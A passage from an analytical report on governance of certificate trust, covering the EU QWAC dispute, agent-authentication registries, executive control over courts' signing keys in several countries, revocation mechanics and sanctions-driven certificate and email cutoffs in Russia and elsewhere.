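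European Signature Dialog (2023), which speaks for European issuers, replied that QWACs were not new and that browsers had accepted them for eight years. That was true, but browsers had chosen which QWAC issuers to trust, and the reply did not address the critics' worry about losing that choice.

The Commission answered that browsers would have to recognise QWACs only to display the website owner's identity. According to its statement, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Amendment 7* (2024), Article 45 placed no restrictions on how browsers set up encrypted connections or checked the keys for them. But in an ordinary secure connection, a single certificate identifies the website and certifies the key that protects the traffic, so a browser that had to accept the identity might have to accept the key as well.

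### What the law says now

The European Union adopted the revised regulation in April 2024. It requires browser makers to recognise and support QWACs and to display the identity data in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt for their first five years in the browser business. The regulation also forbids mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond those it contains.

As an exception, Article 45a lets a browser maker take precautionary measures against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the certificates' loss of integrity. It must promptly tell the Commission, the supervisory body, the issuer and the certificate's holder. The supervisory body then investigates. If it decides not to withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

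This exception is narrow. Google objected to a pattern of poor management at NetLock, and Mozilla objected to the other business of DarkMatter's owner. Neither would clearly count as a breach or a loss of integrity affecting particular certificates. A browser maker with similar worries about a QWAC issuer might have to keep displaying that issuer's certificates until such a problem occurred.

The critics did win a sentence in recital 65 of the preamble that preserves browser makers' freedom to ensure web security, domain authentication and encryption by the means they consider most appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so some tension remains between this freedom and the ban on further requirements.

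Technical standards have since eased much of that tension. They permit two arrangements, which Dikshit and colleagues describe:

- The QWAC can itself secure the connection, but then its issuer must be in the browser's root store as well as on a national list.
- An ordinary certificate can secure the connection while a separate QWAC, bound to it, supplies the owner's name. The browser maker still chooses the roots for the ordinary certificate.

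Under either arrangement, a state cannot get an issuer's encryption keys accepted merely by adding the issuer to its list, so the worst fear of 2023 has not come true in the system as designed. But this protection depends on a technical standard and a recital, which are both easier to change or reinterpret than an explicit article.

The European Commission was due to adopt the reference standards by May 2025 and did so that December. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) applies them only from 6 January 2027, to leave time for audits, and says the Commission should review the rules and update them if necessary. Firefox began verifying and displaying QWACs by default on desktop before that date, with release 153 in 2026, according to Mozilla's *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. The change did not cover Android.

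### Companies or governments

Supporters of Article 45 objected to the browser makers' power as much as to the missing names in the address bar. Nobody elected Google or Apple to judge European issuers. Google also issues certificates through Google Trust Services, so it competes with companies that it can exclude from Chrome. DigitalTrust had made a similar complaint about Mozilla. All four root programs belong to American organisations, so European websites depend on companies that must obey American law, including sanctions.

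Opponents answered that governments are even less suitable. The Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the web* (2023) called it odd to trust governments to regulate encryption, and said the law would move the choice of whom to trust from browsers to states. Kazakhstan had already shown what a state could do with its own root. A European supervisory body is far more constrained and is subject to courts, but it would be investigating an issuer it had approved. The least careful member state's supervisor would also set the level of safety for everyone.

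Dikshit and colleagues sorted the controversy into 20 core arguments and interviewed 15 experts. They concluded that many of the arguments still depended on how the law would be carried out, and noted that several prominent ones addressed the leaked draft rather than the regulation that passed.

For the web, the browser makers have the better case on additions. An issuer that a government has forced into the root store can secretly help that government read people's mail, whereas an unfair removal happens in public and leaves websites free to buy certificates from another issuer. Europe has a fair complaint about removals. Notice, written reasons and a decision by an outside body would be a small burden on Google, and Article 45a comes close to providing them, although it gives the final say to the wrong body.

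An unfair removal would do far more harm in the ministry's face-matching system, where the courts depend on a single certificate office. Suppose the ministry rents the system from a company that keeps its own root store. If the company is free to choose which offices to trust, it can drop the certificate office over a missed audit, and the courts can no longer stop the cameras. If the law makes the company accept every office on a national list, the ministry can decide which offices it must trust by controlling the list. Temporarily blocking an office, with notice to all the courts and a quick ruling, would be safer than either arrangement, provided the judge of the dispute did not answer to the ministry.

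### Who keeps the list of AI agents

Websites have started to face the same choice about AI agents. A shop may want to admit an agent buying for a customer and turn away a program that copies its whole catalogue. The two may look alike to the shop, and either can use a false name.

Cloudflare, an American company that filters traffic for many websites, proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. An agent's developer publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs its requests so that the website, or Cloudflare on its behalf, can check them. The signature identifies the agent's operator but not the individual user. Cloudflare later added a category of "signed agents". Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes these from crawlers, which collect information for a single company, and gives the example of an agent that a user asks to book a flight to New York.

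A signature is of little use to a website that doesn't recognize the signer, so someone has to keep a list of known signers. In *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, the journalist Mathew Ingram describes Cloudflare's plan as an index of agents that the company will verify and approve. Panelists on a TWiT podcast worried that Cloudflare could become a "universal certificate authority for web agents" and upset the neutrality that the open internet relies on.

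Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an advocacy post, concedes that extending an existing product is a rational choice for Cloudflare, but objects to Cloudflare checking the signatures, setting the policy and collecting the statistics, all on its own network. If websites come to treat that network's approval as the normal sign of a good agent, unknown developers will start at a disadvantage however well their agents behave.

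Cloudflare has since proposed a format that would let anyone publish a registry, a plain text list of the addresses where agents' keys can be found. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that a website can load several registries at once and check signatures from any agent they list. This answers the objection in principle, since a university or a consumer group could keep its own list. But most websites will probably keep whatever list their provider supplies, just as most people never open their browser's root store.

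An agent registry is still weaker than a root store. A website that distrusts Cloudflare's list can ignore it, and an unlisted agent can still ask for access. But if many of Cloudflare's customers chose to block unlisted agents, an agent missing from the list could lose access to a large part of the web at once, and its developer would have to take it up with Cloudflare.

Mozilla is backing Private Access Control Tokens, a cross-industry project that aims to let websites distinguish legitimate users and authorised agents from abusive traffic while preserving users' privacy. Websites that adopt it will still have to decide whose tokens to accept.

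## Statutes and charters: executive control of government keys

A government can run its own root, as the state in the face-matching example does, and so check its officials' signatures without relying on Google or Mozilla. The agency in charge of a national root normally belongs to the executive, and so does the interior ministry. A court that orders the ministry to switch off its cameras would then depend on a certificate from the branch it is ruling against.

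Statutes and charters determine who has the legal power to revoke that certificate, but an official who operates the signing machine may be technically able to revoke it without that power.

### The American federal root

The US government's Federal PKI provides the certificates on the cards that civil servants use to enter buildings and log in to computers. Its root is the Federal Common Policy CA, which the General Services Administration's *FICAM Program* calls "the trust anchor for the federal government". GSA, the executive agency that also manages federal buildings and purchasing, operates both the root and the Federal Bridge, a second authority that connects the root to outside PKIs. The bridge and an outside PKI sign cross-certificates for each other, so each side can keep its own root and still check the other's signatures.

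The Federal PKI Policy Authority, a committee, decides who gets these certificates. Its *Federal Public Key Infrastructure Policy Authority Charter* (2021) gives votes only to federal departments, agencies, boards and commissions. Each has one vote, and a motion needs two thirds of the whole voting membership. GSA, the Defense Department and one other agency each supply a co-chair. The committee answers to a council of federal chief information security officers. The charter reserves no seat for the courts or Congress, though its wording might let a judicial agency claim a single vote.

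If a federal court's certificate office depended on this root, the Policy Authority could deny it a certificate by vote. GSA warns applicants for cross-certification that following the published framework does not guarantee approval. The Policy Authority could also authorise GSA's staff to revoke an existing certificate, and it could approve a new office to replace the old one.

The charter provides no appeal. A court could probably review the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary agency actions, and order GSA to restore the certificate. The camera system would reject that order because the court would no longer have a valid key to sign it. GSA's officials would still risk punishment for contempt if they disobeyed it.

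GSA's staff legally need a vote to revoke a certificate, but they could presumably revoke one without it. They have revoked certificates on a large scale for ordinary reasons. In July 2021, they retired an old root after revoking every CA certificate under it that was still valid, according to GSA's *FPKI Ecosystem Changes*.

GSA could also cut off a participant without revoking its certificate. In August 2026 it announced a replacement for the Federal Bridge and listed 11 outside authorities that would receive certificates from the new one. GSA plans to have the root revoke its certificate for the old bridge, so an authority missing from the new list would lose its connection. Another way would be to let the revocation list for the court's certificate expire, because a verifier that fails closed would then reject the court's orders. In 2021 DigiCert, which issues certificates for federal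 agencies, accidentally left an expired revocation list on its servers for about four days, and some card-holders had trouble logging in.

Anyone planning to revoke a CA certificate in the Federal PKI must give two weeks' notice, which GSA publishes. A court could object during that time, but the rule covers only planned changes.

### Congress's printer and the Senate's cards

The Government Publishing Office (GPO) belongs to the legislative branch, although the President appoints its director with the Senate's consent. It publishes documents for all three branches, including the official publications of Congress. GPO set up its own PKI so that readers could verify that documents published only online were official. The Federal Bridge cross-certified this PKI shortly before the GPO Office of Inspector General published its *WebTrust Assessment of GPO's Certification Authority* (2006). Among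 other conditions, the bridge required a compliance review, and the inspector general hired an independent accounting firm to conduct it.

GPO released its first signed public laws in May 2007 and its first signed bills in January 2009. A reader who clicks the eagle-shaped seal on one of these files can check that the certificate is valid and that nobody has changed the text since GPO certified it.

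GPO's link to the executive's PKI has probably lapsed since then. Its certificate from the bridge was due to expire on 25 June 2023, and GSA's *Federal PKI Activity Report* (2023) listed it for removal on a date still to be decided. GPO is not among the 11 authorities due to join the new bridge, and it is missing from the schedule of annual reviews in GSA's *Federal PKI Governance and Compliance Audit Information*. GSA gave no reason, and there is no sign of a dispute.

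GPO went on signing anyway, and a scanned volume of the *Congressional Record* carries a GPO signature dated 25 May 2024. Most readers probably check these signatures with Adobe's software, which comes with Adobe's own list of trusted roots, so they may never notice that the bridge certificate is gone. A program that accepted only chains leading to the executive's root could reject the same file. GPO's own PKI therefore protects its signatures only when the person checking them can verify GPO's key without relying on the executive.

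The Senate buys part of its PKI from WidePoint, a commercial provider that the Federal Bridge has cross-certified. Since 2023, WidePoint has supplied the intermediate certificate that the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, who is responsible for security there, uses to issue login cards. If GSA cut WidePoint off, Senate cards and those of WidePoint's other customers would stop working at agencies that rely on the federal root. Senate cards would still work on any Senate system that trusts WidePoint directly. WidePoint itself could revoke the Senate's certificate alone. This kind of dependence is more serious when a court's supplier is in another country.

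### Court orders and the .gov domain

GSA's review schedule lists no courts, and US federal judges generally don't need a certificate from the Federal PKI to make an order binding. A statute still requires writs to carry the court's seal and the clerk's signature. Court staff enter most orders in the courts' electronic filing system, where anyone who doubts a copy can look up the case. The Administrative Office of the US Courts, part of the judiciary, maintains the software, so the executive has no certificate to revoke.

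If the face-matching system looked up each stop order in an American court's records, it would probably use an address ending in uscourts.gov. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has run the .gov domain since 2021 under the DOTGOV Act of 2020, which requires it to make .gov names generally available to government bodies. The Act does not give CISA authority to decide which court orders are valid.

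Technically, CISA's position is stronger. Whoever controls the .gov registry can direct a court's web address to a different computer. Certificate authorities usually verify a website by checking who controls its domain, so the false site's operator could then get a valid certificate. The face-matching system would read false records that omit the stop order. Court staff would quickly notice that their website was gone, and the new certificate would normally appear in the transparency logs. The courts could prevent the deception by signing their records, but someone would then have to certify the signing key.

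### Brazil's courts under an executive root

Brazil's judiciary has its own certificate authority, directly beneath a root that the executive runs. Provisional Measure 2.200-2 of August 2001 created the national PKI, ICP-Brasil. The National Institute of Information Technology (ITI), a federal agency, operates the root, and a steering committee sets the rules. The measure gives seven of the committee's seats to ministries and presidential offices, five to civil society representatives whom the President appoints, and none to the judiciary.

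The judiciary's certificate authority is AC-JUS. Under the measure, the root authority issues, revokes and manages the certificates of authorities at this level. ITI could therefore revoke AC-JUS's certificate by an administrative decision under the committee's rules, and every certificate that depended on AC-JUS would fail. The judiciary could challenge the decision in a federal court, but the government would almost certainly object that judges were ruling on a dispute about their own keys.

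The measure also forbids the root authority to issue certificates to end users, so ITI could not lawfully certify a false judge itself. It would have to find or accredit another authority willing to do it, which would involve more people and leave more documents. The ban has only legal force, since the root key could sign a false judge's certificate as easily as a genuine authority's.

A 2006 Brazilian law on electronic court proceedings accepts signatures based on a certificate or made through a user account registered with the judiciary. If ITI revoked AC-JUS's certificate, judges could therefore keep signing ordinary documents in the courts' own systems. The camera system would still reject their orders if its designers had built it to accept only certificate-based signatures.

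### Ukraine's ministry and its list

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation decides by order which providers of electronic signatures are on the national Trusted List. In June 2026 it added six certificates belonging to "Military Unit 2428" of the State Border Guard Service. The ministry also performs the functions of the Central Certification Authority, which had issued the six certificates. The authority's notice, *New certificates of the qualified trust services provider "Military Unit 2428"* (2026), came two days after the ministerial order of 15 June. It cites that order, the relevant article of the law on electronic trust services, and the ministry's procedure for keeping the list.

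If a court used a listed provider, the ministry could issue an order of the same kind to refuse the provider's next certificates or remove the existing ones, if it could point to a ground in the law. The citations in the notice help a court, because they identify a legal act that an administrative judge could annul. But the camera system would stop accepting the court's orders as soon as it downloaded the new list, probably long before the case was over.

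Adding a provider can be as dangerous as removing one. The notice defines the purpose of the border guard's certificates by service and algorithm, such as certifying signatures and time stamps, but does not specify whose signatures the unit may certify. The unit presumably serves its own staff, but if the verifier accepted any listed provider for any institution, a military unit could certify a key in a court's name and the system would obey orders signed with it. A separate rule naming the one provider that may certify keys for courts would prevent this, as long as the ministry could not change the rule by itself.

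### Spain's decree on regional systems

Spain's Royal Decree-Law 14/2019 concerned the central government's power over the regions. The cabinet adopted it on 31 October 2019, while Catalan leaders were promoting a "digital republic" with its own identity system.

The decree required regional and local authorities to get permission from the central government before using their own login or signature systems, other than those based on recognised certificates. The responsible ministry could refuse only on grounds of public security, after a binding report from the interior ministry. If it did not reply within three months, the request failed. The decree also suspended the use of blockchain-based identity systems until there was national legislation, and required that legislation to make the central administration an intermediate authority. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly,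 so it might have given Catalonia an identity system without a central root in Madrid.

Spain has since replaced the permission requirement with a notice requirement. A region now informs the ministry and waits two months, during which the central government can go to court if it sees a threat to public security. To stop the system, the central government now has to persuade a judge, whereas before it could refuse permission by not replying. The Constitutional Court upheld the decree's main provisions in 2023.

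The decree also widened the cabinet's power to take over or intervene in telecommunications networks, exceptionally and temporarily, when public order or national security is at risk. Suppose the face-matching cameras belong to a national ministry, and a regional court sends an order to shut them off over a network that the region runs. The cabinet could take control of the network without interfering with the court's certificate, and the order might never arrive. Spain's Supreme Court could review the cabinet's decision, but the cameras would probably keep running in the meantime.

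### One root or one for each branch

None of these charters, notices or certificate logs records an executive refusing, revoking or replacing a court's certificate to escape a ruling. The lack of recorded cases is weak reassurance, because the executive agencies wrote most of the records. It also reflects how little courts have relied on such certificates to control machines. At present, revoking a judge's certificate would be an inconvenience, because the judge could still print the order and have someone deliver it.

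A single executive root has advantages. Running a root properly takes guarded rooms, special hardware and trained staff. The Federal PKI requires annual audits, and a small judicial office might struggle to meet the same standard. Under a common policy, one competent team can replace a weak algorithm everywhere at once. Ministers also have to answer to a legislature if the root fails, whereas judges who ran one would in effect supervise themselves.

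Another argument for executive control is constitutional. Courts have always depended on the executive to carry out their judgments, as Alexander Hamilton pointed out in *Federalist* No. 78 in 1788. The US Marshals, who enforce federal court orders, belong to the Justice Department. If judges can accept that, they can presumably accept an executive agency certifying their keys.

The comparison with marshals is only partly reassuring, because a marshal who refuses to enforce an order disobeys it personally, after reading it, and can be called before the judge to explain. If GSA's staff revoke a certificate for a plausible technical reason, every machine that depends on it rejects the court's orders without anyone else having to disobey. The staff may not know which rulings they have blocked.

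Separate roots would remove the executive's power to revoke. GPO's experience suggests that another branch can run its own PKI for years and connect it to the executive's when that is useful. But a separate root helps only if the verifier contains it, and the ministry that runs the cameras would still be able to delete the courts' root from its own system. A statute can forbid this, and an inspector from outside the ministry would have to check that the root was still there.

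A single executive root is probably the right choice for staff cards and tax forms, but not for orders that bind the executive. The extra cost of a judicial root for those orders should be modest, because it would serve a few courts and sign rarely. The courts could divide custody of its key among several judges and have outsiders audit the root. The legislature would also have to give someone other than the ministry the power to suspend the root if its key is stolen.

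## Records of revoked certificates and withdrawn services

Commercial issuers have withdrawn certificates from Russian organisations because of sanctions, and a prosecutor, a bank and an oil refiner have lost access to email they rented from an American company. Those who lost these services were all operating lawfully where they were based. No executive is on record as revoking a court's certificate to escape a ruling.

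### How a verifier learns of a revocation

Revoking a certificate doesn't change the holder's copy, which still has a valid signature and a future expiry date, so every verifier has to learn of the revocation from another source.

The oldest method is a signed revocation list. The issuer adds the certificate's serial number, the date and usually a reason, then signs the whole list. A verifier downloads it, checks the signature and searches for the serial number. Each list gives the date of the next one, and verifiers usually keep their copy until then. If an issuer publishes once a week, a certificate revoked an hour after publication can keep working for nearly seven days.

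An online status check is quicker. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number to the issuer's server, which returns a signed "good", "revoked" or "unknown". But the issuer then learns who is visiting which website, and every visit has to wait for the server's reply. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, closed its status servers in August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. In a variant called stapling, the website fetches a signed answer about its own certificate and sends it to visitors, so they don't need to contact the issuer.

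In a third method, browser makers collect the issuers' lists and send their users a compressed version. Chrome's version is meant mainly for emergencies and leaves out many routine revocations, while Firefox's aims to cover nearly all revoked website certificates. This method keeps users' visits private and adds no delay, but the browser maker decides what goes into the list.

Software varies widely in how it handles revoked certificates because the online check worked badly. Most browsers accepted a certificate when the status server did not answer, since otherwise an outage at one large issuer would have made all its customers' websites unreachable. But an attacker who can pose as a website can usually block the status check too. Google gave this as a reason when it dropped routine online checks from Chrome in 2012. The standard libraries of Python and Go accept a revoked certificate unless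 the programmer adds a check. A revoked certificate may therefore fail in Firefox, work in Chrome, and keep working in an AI agent written in Python until it expires.

### Refusing to renew

Because revocation is unreliable, the CA/Browser Forum has been shortening certificate lifetimes instead. A stolen key is less useful if its certificate expires in a few weeks. The Forum approved the current schedule in April 2025, according to *CA/Browser Forum Updates*, a customer guide from the Swiss certificate issuer SwissSign.

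| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Average time left after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | 199 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

The last column assumes that the holder renews on the final day and that the issuer refuses at a random moment, which leaves the holder half the certificate's lifetime on average. Most holders renew earlier and would have somewhat longer. Issuers tend to go a little below the limits, and SwissSign plans lifetimes of 98 days and then 45. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last six days. The Forum does not require revocation information for certificates that short, because they would expire before a revocation had spread.

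An issuer that wants to cut someone off hardly needs to revoke their certificate. It can refuse to renew the certificate and let it expire. Refusal works better in one respect, because the expiry date is in the certificate and practically every verifier checks it, including programs that never download a revocation list. Refusal also leaves less evidence, because a revocation appears with a date on a signed public list, whereas an outsider who sees a certificate expire can't tell whether the issuer refused to replace it or the owner forgot.

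Shorter certificate lifetimes still make the web safer because they limit the use of stolen keys, which are a much more common problem than hostile issuers. A hostile issuer is a greater concern for a court that has no other issuer to turn to. If the court in the face-matching example had a 47-day certificate, the judicial certificate office could stop it from signing valid orders within seven weeks by losing its renewal paperwork.

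### When no list arrives

If the court signs its stop order and the ministry's verifier cannot get a current revocation list, the result depends on whether the verifier fails closed (rejects the order) or fails open (accepts it).

| Situation | Fail closed | Fail open |
|---|---|---|
| The court's key is good, but no list arrives | Refuses the stop order, and the cameras keep running | Accepts it, and the cameras stop |
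| A thief signs with the court's revoked key, and no list arrives | Refuses the forged order | Accepts it, and the ban is lifted |
| The office has wrongly revoked the court's certificate, and the list arrives | Refuses the stop order | Refuses the stop order |

Failing open protects the court if the office stops publishing revocation lists, which the office could describe as a technical fault, but not if the office wrongly revokes the court's certificate and AI systems receive the updated list.

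Engineers could set a different rule for each kind of order. The verifier could fail open for an order that stops the cameras and fail closed for one that restarts them. A thief with a revoked key could then do no worse than switch the system off, though that would still let a criminal gang with an old court key disable the cameras for an evening. If the ministry cut the connection, it would weaken its own position, because the court could still stop the cameras but nobody could restart them until the lists returned. A system that dispatches ambulances would need the reverse rule, because wrongly stopping it is the more harmful mistake.

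Revocation dates are another weak point because the issuer sets them. Programs that check signed software often accept a signature if a trusted timestamp shows it was made before the signing certificate was revoked. If the ministry's system followed the same rule, an official who revoked the court's certificate on Tuesday could enter Sunday's date and void an order the court signed on Monday.

### Russia in 2022

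After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, several certificate authorities stopped serving Russian customers. DigiCert, one of the largest American issuers, paused issuing and reissuing every type of certificate connected with Russia and Belarus, including those for their national domains. The pause went further than the sanctions lists DigiCert cited, which named particular parties. Böck reports in *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions* that Sectigo also withdrew, and that some issuers revoked existing certificates while others refused to issue new ones.

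The Russian government responded with its own certificate issuer, which gave out free certificates through Gosuslugi, the state services site. Browsers outside Russia did not trust the new root certificate, so the authorities told people to install it themselves or use a Russian browser, Yandex or Atom. About 200 domains initially received notice of the new certificates, but using them was not mandatory, according to TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*.

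Few Russian websites used the state issuer's certificates, because plenty of foreign issuers remained. In June 2026 the network-data company IPinfo examined about 165,000 .ru domains with valid certificates and found that 17 used certificates from the state issuer, while about 74% used Let's Encrypt (*GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites*, 2026).

### GlobalSign's revocations in June 2026

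GlobalSign began in Belgium in 1996 and now belongs to the Japanese group GMO. At 4:10 a.m. Moscow time on 13 June 2026, it started revoking certificates it had sold to Russian companies. The head of its Russian subsidiary, Dmitry Ryzhikov, announced this in a letter to the firm's Russian partners. The newspaper RBC saw the letter, and CNews' *Рунету объявили войну* (2026) summarises its report. The next day T-Bank sent its customers text messages warning of trouble with Russian websites and apps.

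A source told RBC that 15,000 to 20,000 domains were on the list for revocation. Later articles often report this as the number of domains that lost their certificates. Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* more carefully describes the domains as threatened and adds that the number of companies affected was unclear. The second wave is better documented. Antipov (2026) reported it on 18 June in *Сломанный HTTPS и предупреждения в браузерах*, and TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026) puts it at 310 domains belonging to 44 companies, including the oil company Rosneft, Gazprombank and the diamond producer Alrosa.

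Estimates of GlobalSign's share in Russia depend on what is counted. IPinfo found its certificates on 13.4% of the .ru sites in its sample, or about 22,000, compared with roughly 1% of sites worldwide. CNews puts GlobalSign at no more than 5% of the Russian market. A reply beneath IPinfo's post quotes Cloudflare's figures for newly logged .ru certificates, which put GlobalSign's share at about 0.7%. Counts of new certificates favour Let's Encrypt because its customers renew every couple of months, while a GlobalSign customer might renew once a year. The count of sites is the most useful of the three for judging how many organisations would have to act.

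GlobalSign had been losing Russian sites for months, according to IPinfo. The number of domains peaked at about 30,000 in October 2025 and had fallen by roughly 27% by 15 June. The revocations had started only two days earlier, so most of the fall must have another cause. Some owners may have left because they expected trouble, or GlobalSign may already have been declining renewals.

Most owners could get a replacement certificate from another issuer, which takes minutes for an ordinary website. Mobile apps were harder to repair because some accept only one particular certificate, a practice called pinning. If that certificate changes, the app stops working until users install an update. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the hosting company RUVDS, told RBC that Russian firms would find it extremely difficult to quickly get such updates through foreign app stores.

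### The rule of 4 May

In his letter, Ryzhikov blamed the CA/Browser Forum. He wrote that new rules in force from 4 May 2026 barred issuers from serving companies on sanctions lists and required them to check those lists. IPinfo, CNews and TechRadar repeated this explanation.

CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) covers extended validation (EV) certificates, for which an issuer verifies that the applicant is a real, registered company. The issuer must also check whether the applicant is on any list that prohibits doing business with it under the law of the countries where the issuer operates, and must not issue the certificate if the applicant is listed. Issuers with American operations must check the US Treasury's list of blocked persons and two Commerce Department lists, and those operating elsewhere must check the local equivalents.

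The rule was very probably not new, however. Version 2.0.2 of the guidelines took effect on 4 May, but it came from a ballot called "2025 Cleanup". *Discussion Period Begins* (Aleksieieva, 2026), the message that put the ballot to the Forum, lists corrected links, tidier definitions and similar repairs, and its summary doesn't mention sanctions. The Russian technology site OpenNET compared the old and new versions and found the passages on sanctions unchanged. It traced the requirement back to at least 2022 in *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026). *Denied Lists and Other Legal Block Lists*, a section of the rules for signing software, has nearly the same wording. GlobalSign had published its own *Public Sanctions Policy* in April 2023.

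The rule is also narrower than the press reports suggest. It applies to EV certificates, not to the simpler kind most websites use, and the passage on sanctions lists forbids issuing certificates but does not require anyone to revoke them.

European law is a more likely cause. GlobalSign's Belgian company must obey EU sanctions, which since 2024 have restricted IT services to Russian companies. OpenNET suggests that GlobalSign relied on an exception for services that keep the internet secure, and that its lawyers or a regulator then decided that selling certificates was an ordinary commercial service. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and it would explain the timing only if something changed that spring. The cause given in the letter is best treated as a reported claim, not an established fact.

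The uncertainty mattered to the companies that lost their certificates because their options depended on who was behind the decision. They could have complained to the Forum's members if the Forum had really imposed a new rule, but they needed a lawyer in Brussels if a Belgian regulator had changed its position. The Russian subsidiary, whose staff they could reach, said it had no legal or technical means of influencing the decision.

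### Let's Encrypt's sanctions clause

With about three quarters of Russian sites using Let's Encrypt, a change in its terms would matter far more than GlobalSign's departure. Let's Encrypt published such a change nine days before the GlobalSign revocations began. Version 1.7 of its *Subscriber Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, required anyone requesting a certificate to promise that they were not located in, organised under the laws of, or ordinarily resident in a country under comprehensive US sanctions, and that they were not a prohibited party under American or other applicable sanctions. They also had to promise that no such person or body owned, controlled or directed them. If any of these promises stopped being true, they had to request revocation immediately.

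Borisov (2026), in *Let's Encrypt Certificate Rules Now Include U.S. Sanctions Warranties*, pointed out that the clause was a promise by the customer and introduced no new technical check. Let's Encrypt had not announced that it was blocking whole countries. Russia as a whole is not under comprehensive US sanctions, although the occupied parts of Ukraine are. Taken literally, though, the clause would have excluded every ordinary blogger in Iran.

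Let's Encrypt withdrew it a month later and apologised. Version 1.8, dated 6 July, replaces the promises with a right to decline, without prior notice, to issue certificates to anyone Let's Encrypt determines sanctions law prohibits it from serving. Let's Encrypt said that its practice had never changed. It issues certificates to non-governmental people and organisations in several comprehensively sanctioned countries under exemptions in American law meant to keep internet communication available.

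This is reassuring for the blogger, but a court in such a country is a governmental body and could not count on the exemptions that Let's Encrypt describes. Both versions of the agreement also allow Let's Encrypt to refuse any request "in its sole discretion", for any lawful reason, including reasons the agreement doesn't mention. Nothing suggests that Let's Encrypt has abused this power, but its customers' security depends more on its restraint and on American law than on their contract.

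### From a foreign issuer to the state root

Some of the Russian organisations that lost their certificates went to HARICA, a Greek academic issuer, and then to TrustAsia in China, according to TechRadar. The Forum's rule permits this because it refers to the law of the countries where an issuer operates, so an issuer in Shanghai may be able to accept a company that Belgium requires an issuer to refuse. But TrustAsia's certificates work in Chrome and Safari only as long as Google and Apple continue to trust its root.

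Others turned to the state, and by August seven major Russian banks were using certificates from the government's root, which no mainstream browser trusts. Customers who opened these banks' websites in Chrome saw a security warning. The Ministry of Digital Development advised people to install the root and called it safe.

Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service claims in *The russians Will Burn Through Millions of Rubles* (2026) that the website of Russia's tax service would not load in standard browsers, and that a large company would need 10 to 50 million roubles and up to half a year to convert its systems to state certificates. The agency belongs to one side in the war and gives no source for its estimates. It also claims that more than 20,000 domains remained without international certificates. That figure looks like the upper end of RBC's June estimate of the domains at risk, which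 does not account for the replacements.

The Russian state could use its root certificate to intercept encrypted traffic, as Kazakhstan did in 2019. Chrome does not require certificates issued under a user-installed root to appear in a transparency log, so a false certificate might leave no public trace. Yandex said in 2022 that its browser would accept the state's certificates only for websites on a published list, which would limit the danger unless the list or the browser changed. TechRadar reports that researchers warned of interception in 2022 and again in 2026, but it describes no actual case.

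The sanctions were aimed at companies such as Rosneft and Gazprombank, but they also gave ordinary bank customers a practical reason to install a key that the Russian state could use to read their mail.

### A prosecutor, a bank and a refinery

Suppliers can also withdraw services other than certificates. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

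Microsoft denied that it had ever ceased or suspended its services to the ICC, but in the same statement it mentioned a process that had led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Evidently Khan lost his email while the rest of the court kept theirs. The statement left open whether Microsoft or the court's own staff had closed his account, and there is no public report that he ever got it back. The court responded by deciding to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German state. It confirmed the decision in October 2025.

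Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch-licensed bank owned by Russia's Alfa-Bank. On 6 April 2022 the United States put both banks on its list of blocked parties. Business partners and software suppliers stopped dealing with Amsterdam Trade Bank, and 16 days later, on 22 April, a court in Amsterdam declared it bankrupt, although by most accounts it had enough money to pay its debts. Microsoft had blocked the bank's access to its email and files, and the court-appointed trustees reportedly had to sue to get at them. The Dutch deposit guarantee covered savers up to €100,000, and the US Treasury later permitted transactions needed to wind the bank down.

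On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services, although India does not recognise European sanctions and the United States had not sanctioned Nayara. Nayara moved some of its mail to the Indian provider Rediff and sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it could not reach its own data despite having paid in full for its licences. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, about eight days after the suspension and before the court had ruled.

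Nayara's lawsuit seems to have helped, though nobody outside Microsoft can say whether it was decisive. Nayara had two advantages that the Dutch bank lacked: the sanctions came from a power other than Microsoft's own government, and a court in a very large market was about to hear the case.

### Lawful sanctions and lawful customers

The suppliers have a reasonable defence, because parliaments and governments adopted these sanctions under their own laws, and a company that ignores them risks heavy fines or prosecution. States have long been able to forbid exports to an enemy, and a certificate for Gazprombank is an export. People on the EU's sanctions list can challenge their listing in EU courts. Letting Microsoft or GlobalSign choose which sanctions to obey would be no better, since private companies would then be making foreign policy.

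However, the targets had not broken the law where they operated. The ICC's judges were applying a treaty that some 125 states had joined, Dutch regulators had licensed the bank, and Indian law allowed Nayara to refine Russian oil. The three cases also differ a good deal. The same legal instrument was used to withdraw services from a bank that helps to pay for an invasion, which is an ordinary use of economic pressure, and from a prosecutor because of an arrest warrant, which is pressure on a court.

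Suppliers also have a reason to go further than the law demands, so a customer can lose service even if it is not on a sanctions list. A company that serves a sanctioned customer by mistake may face a large penalty, while one that cuts off a lawful customer usually faces only a complaint. DigiCert paused certificates for whole national domains, and Microsoft restored Nayara's services within days, which suggests that the law had not clearly required it to suspend them.

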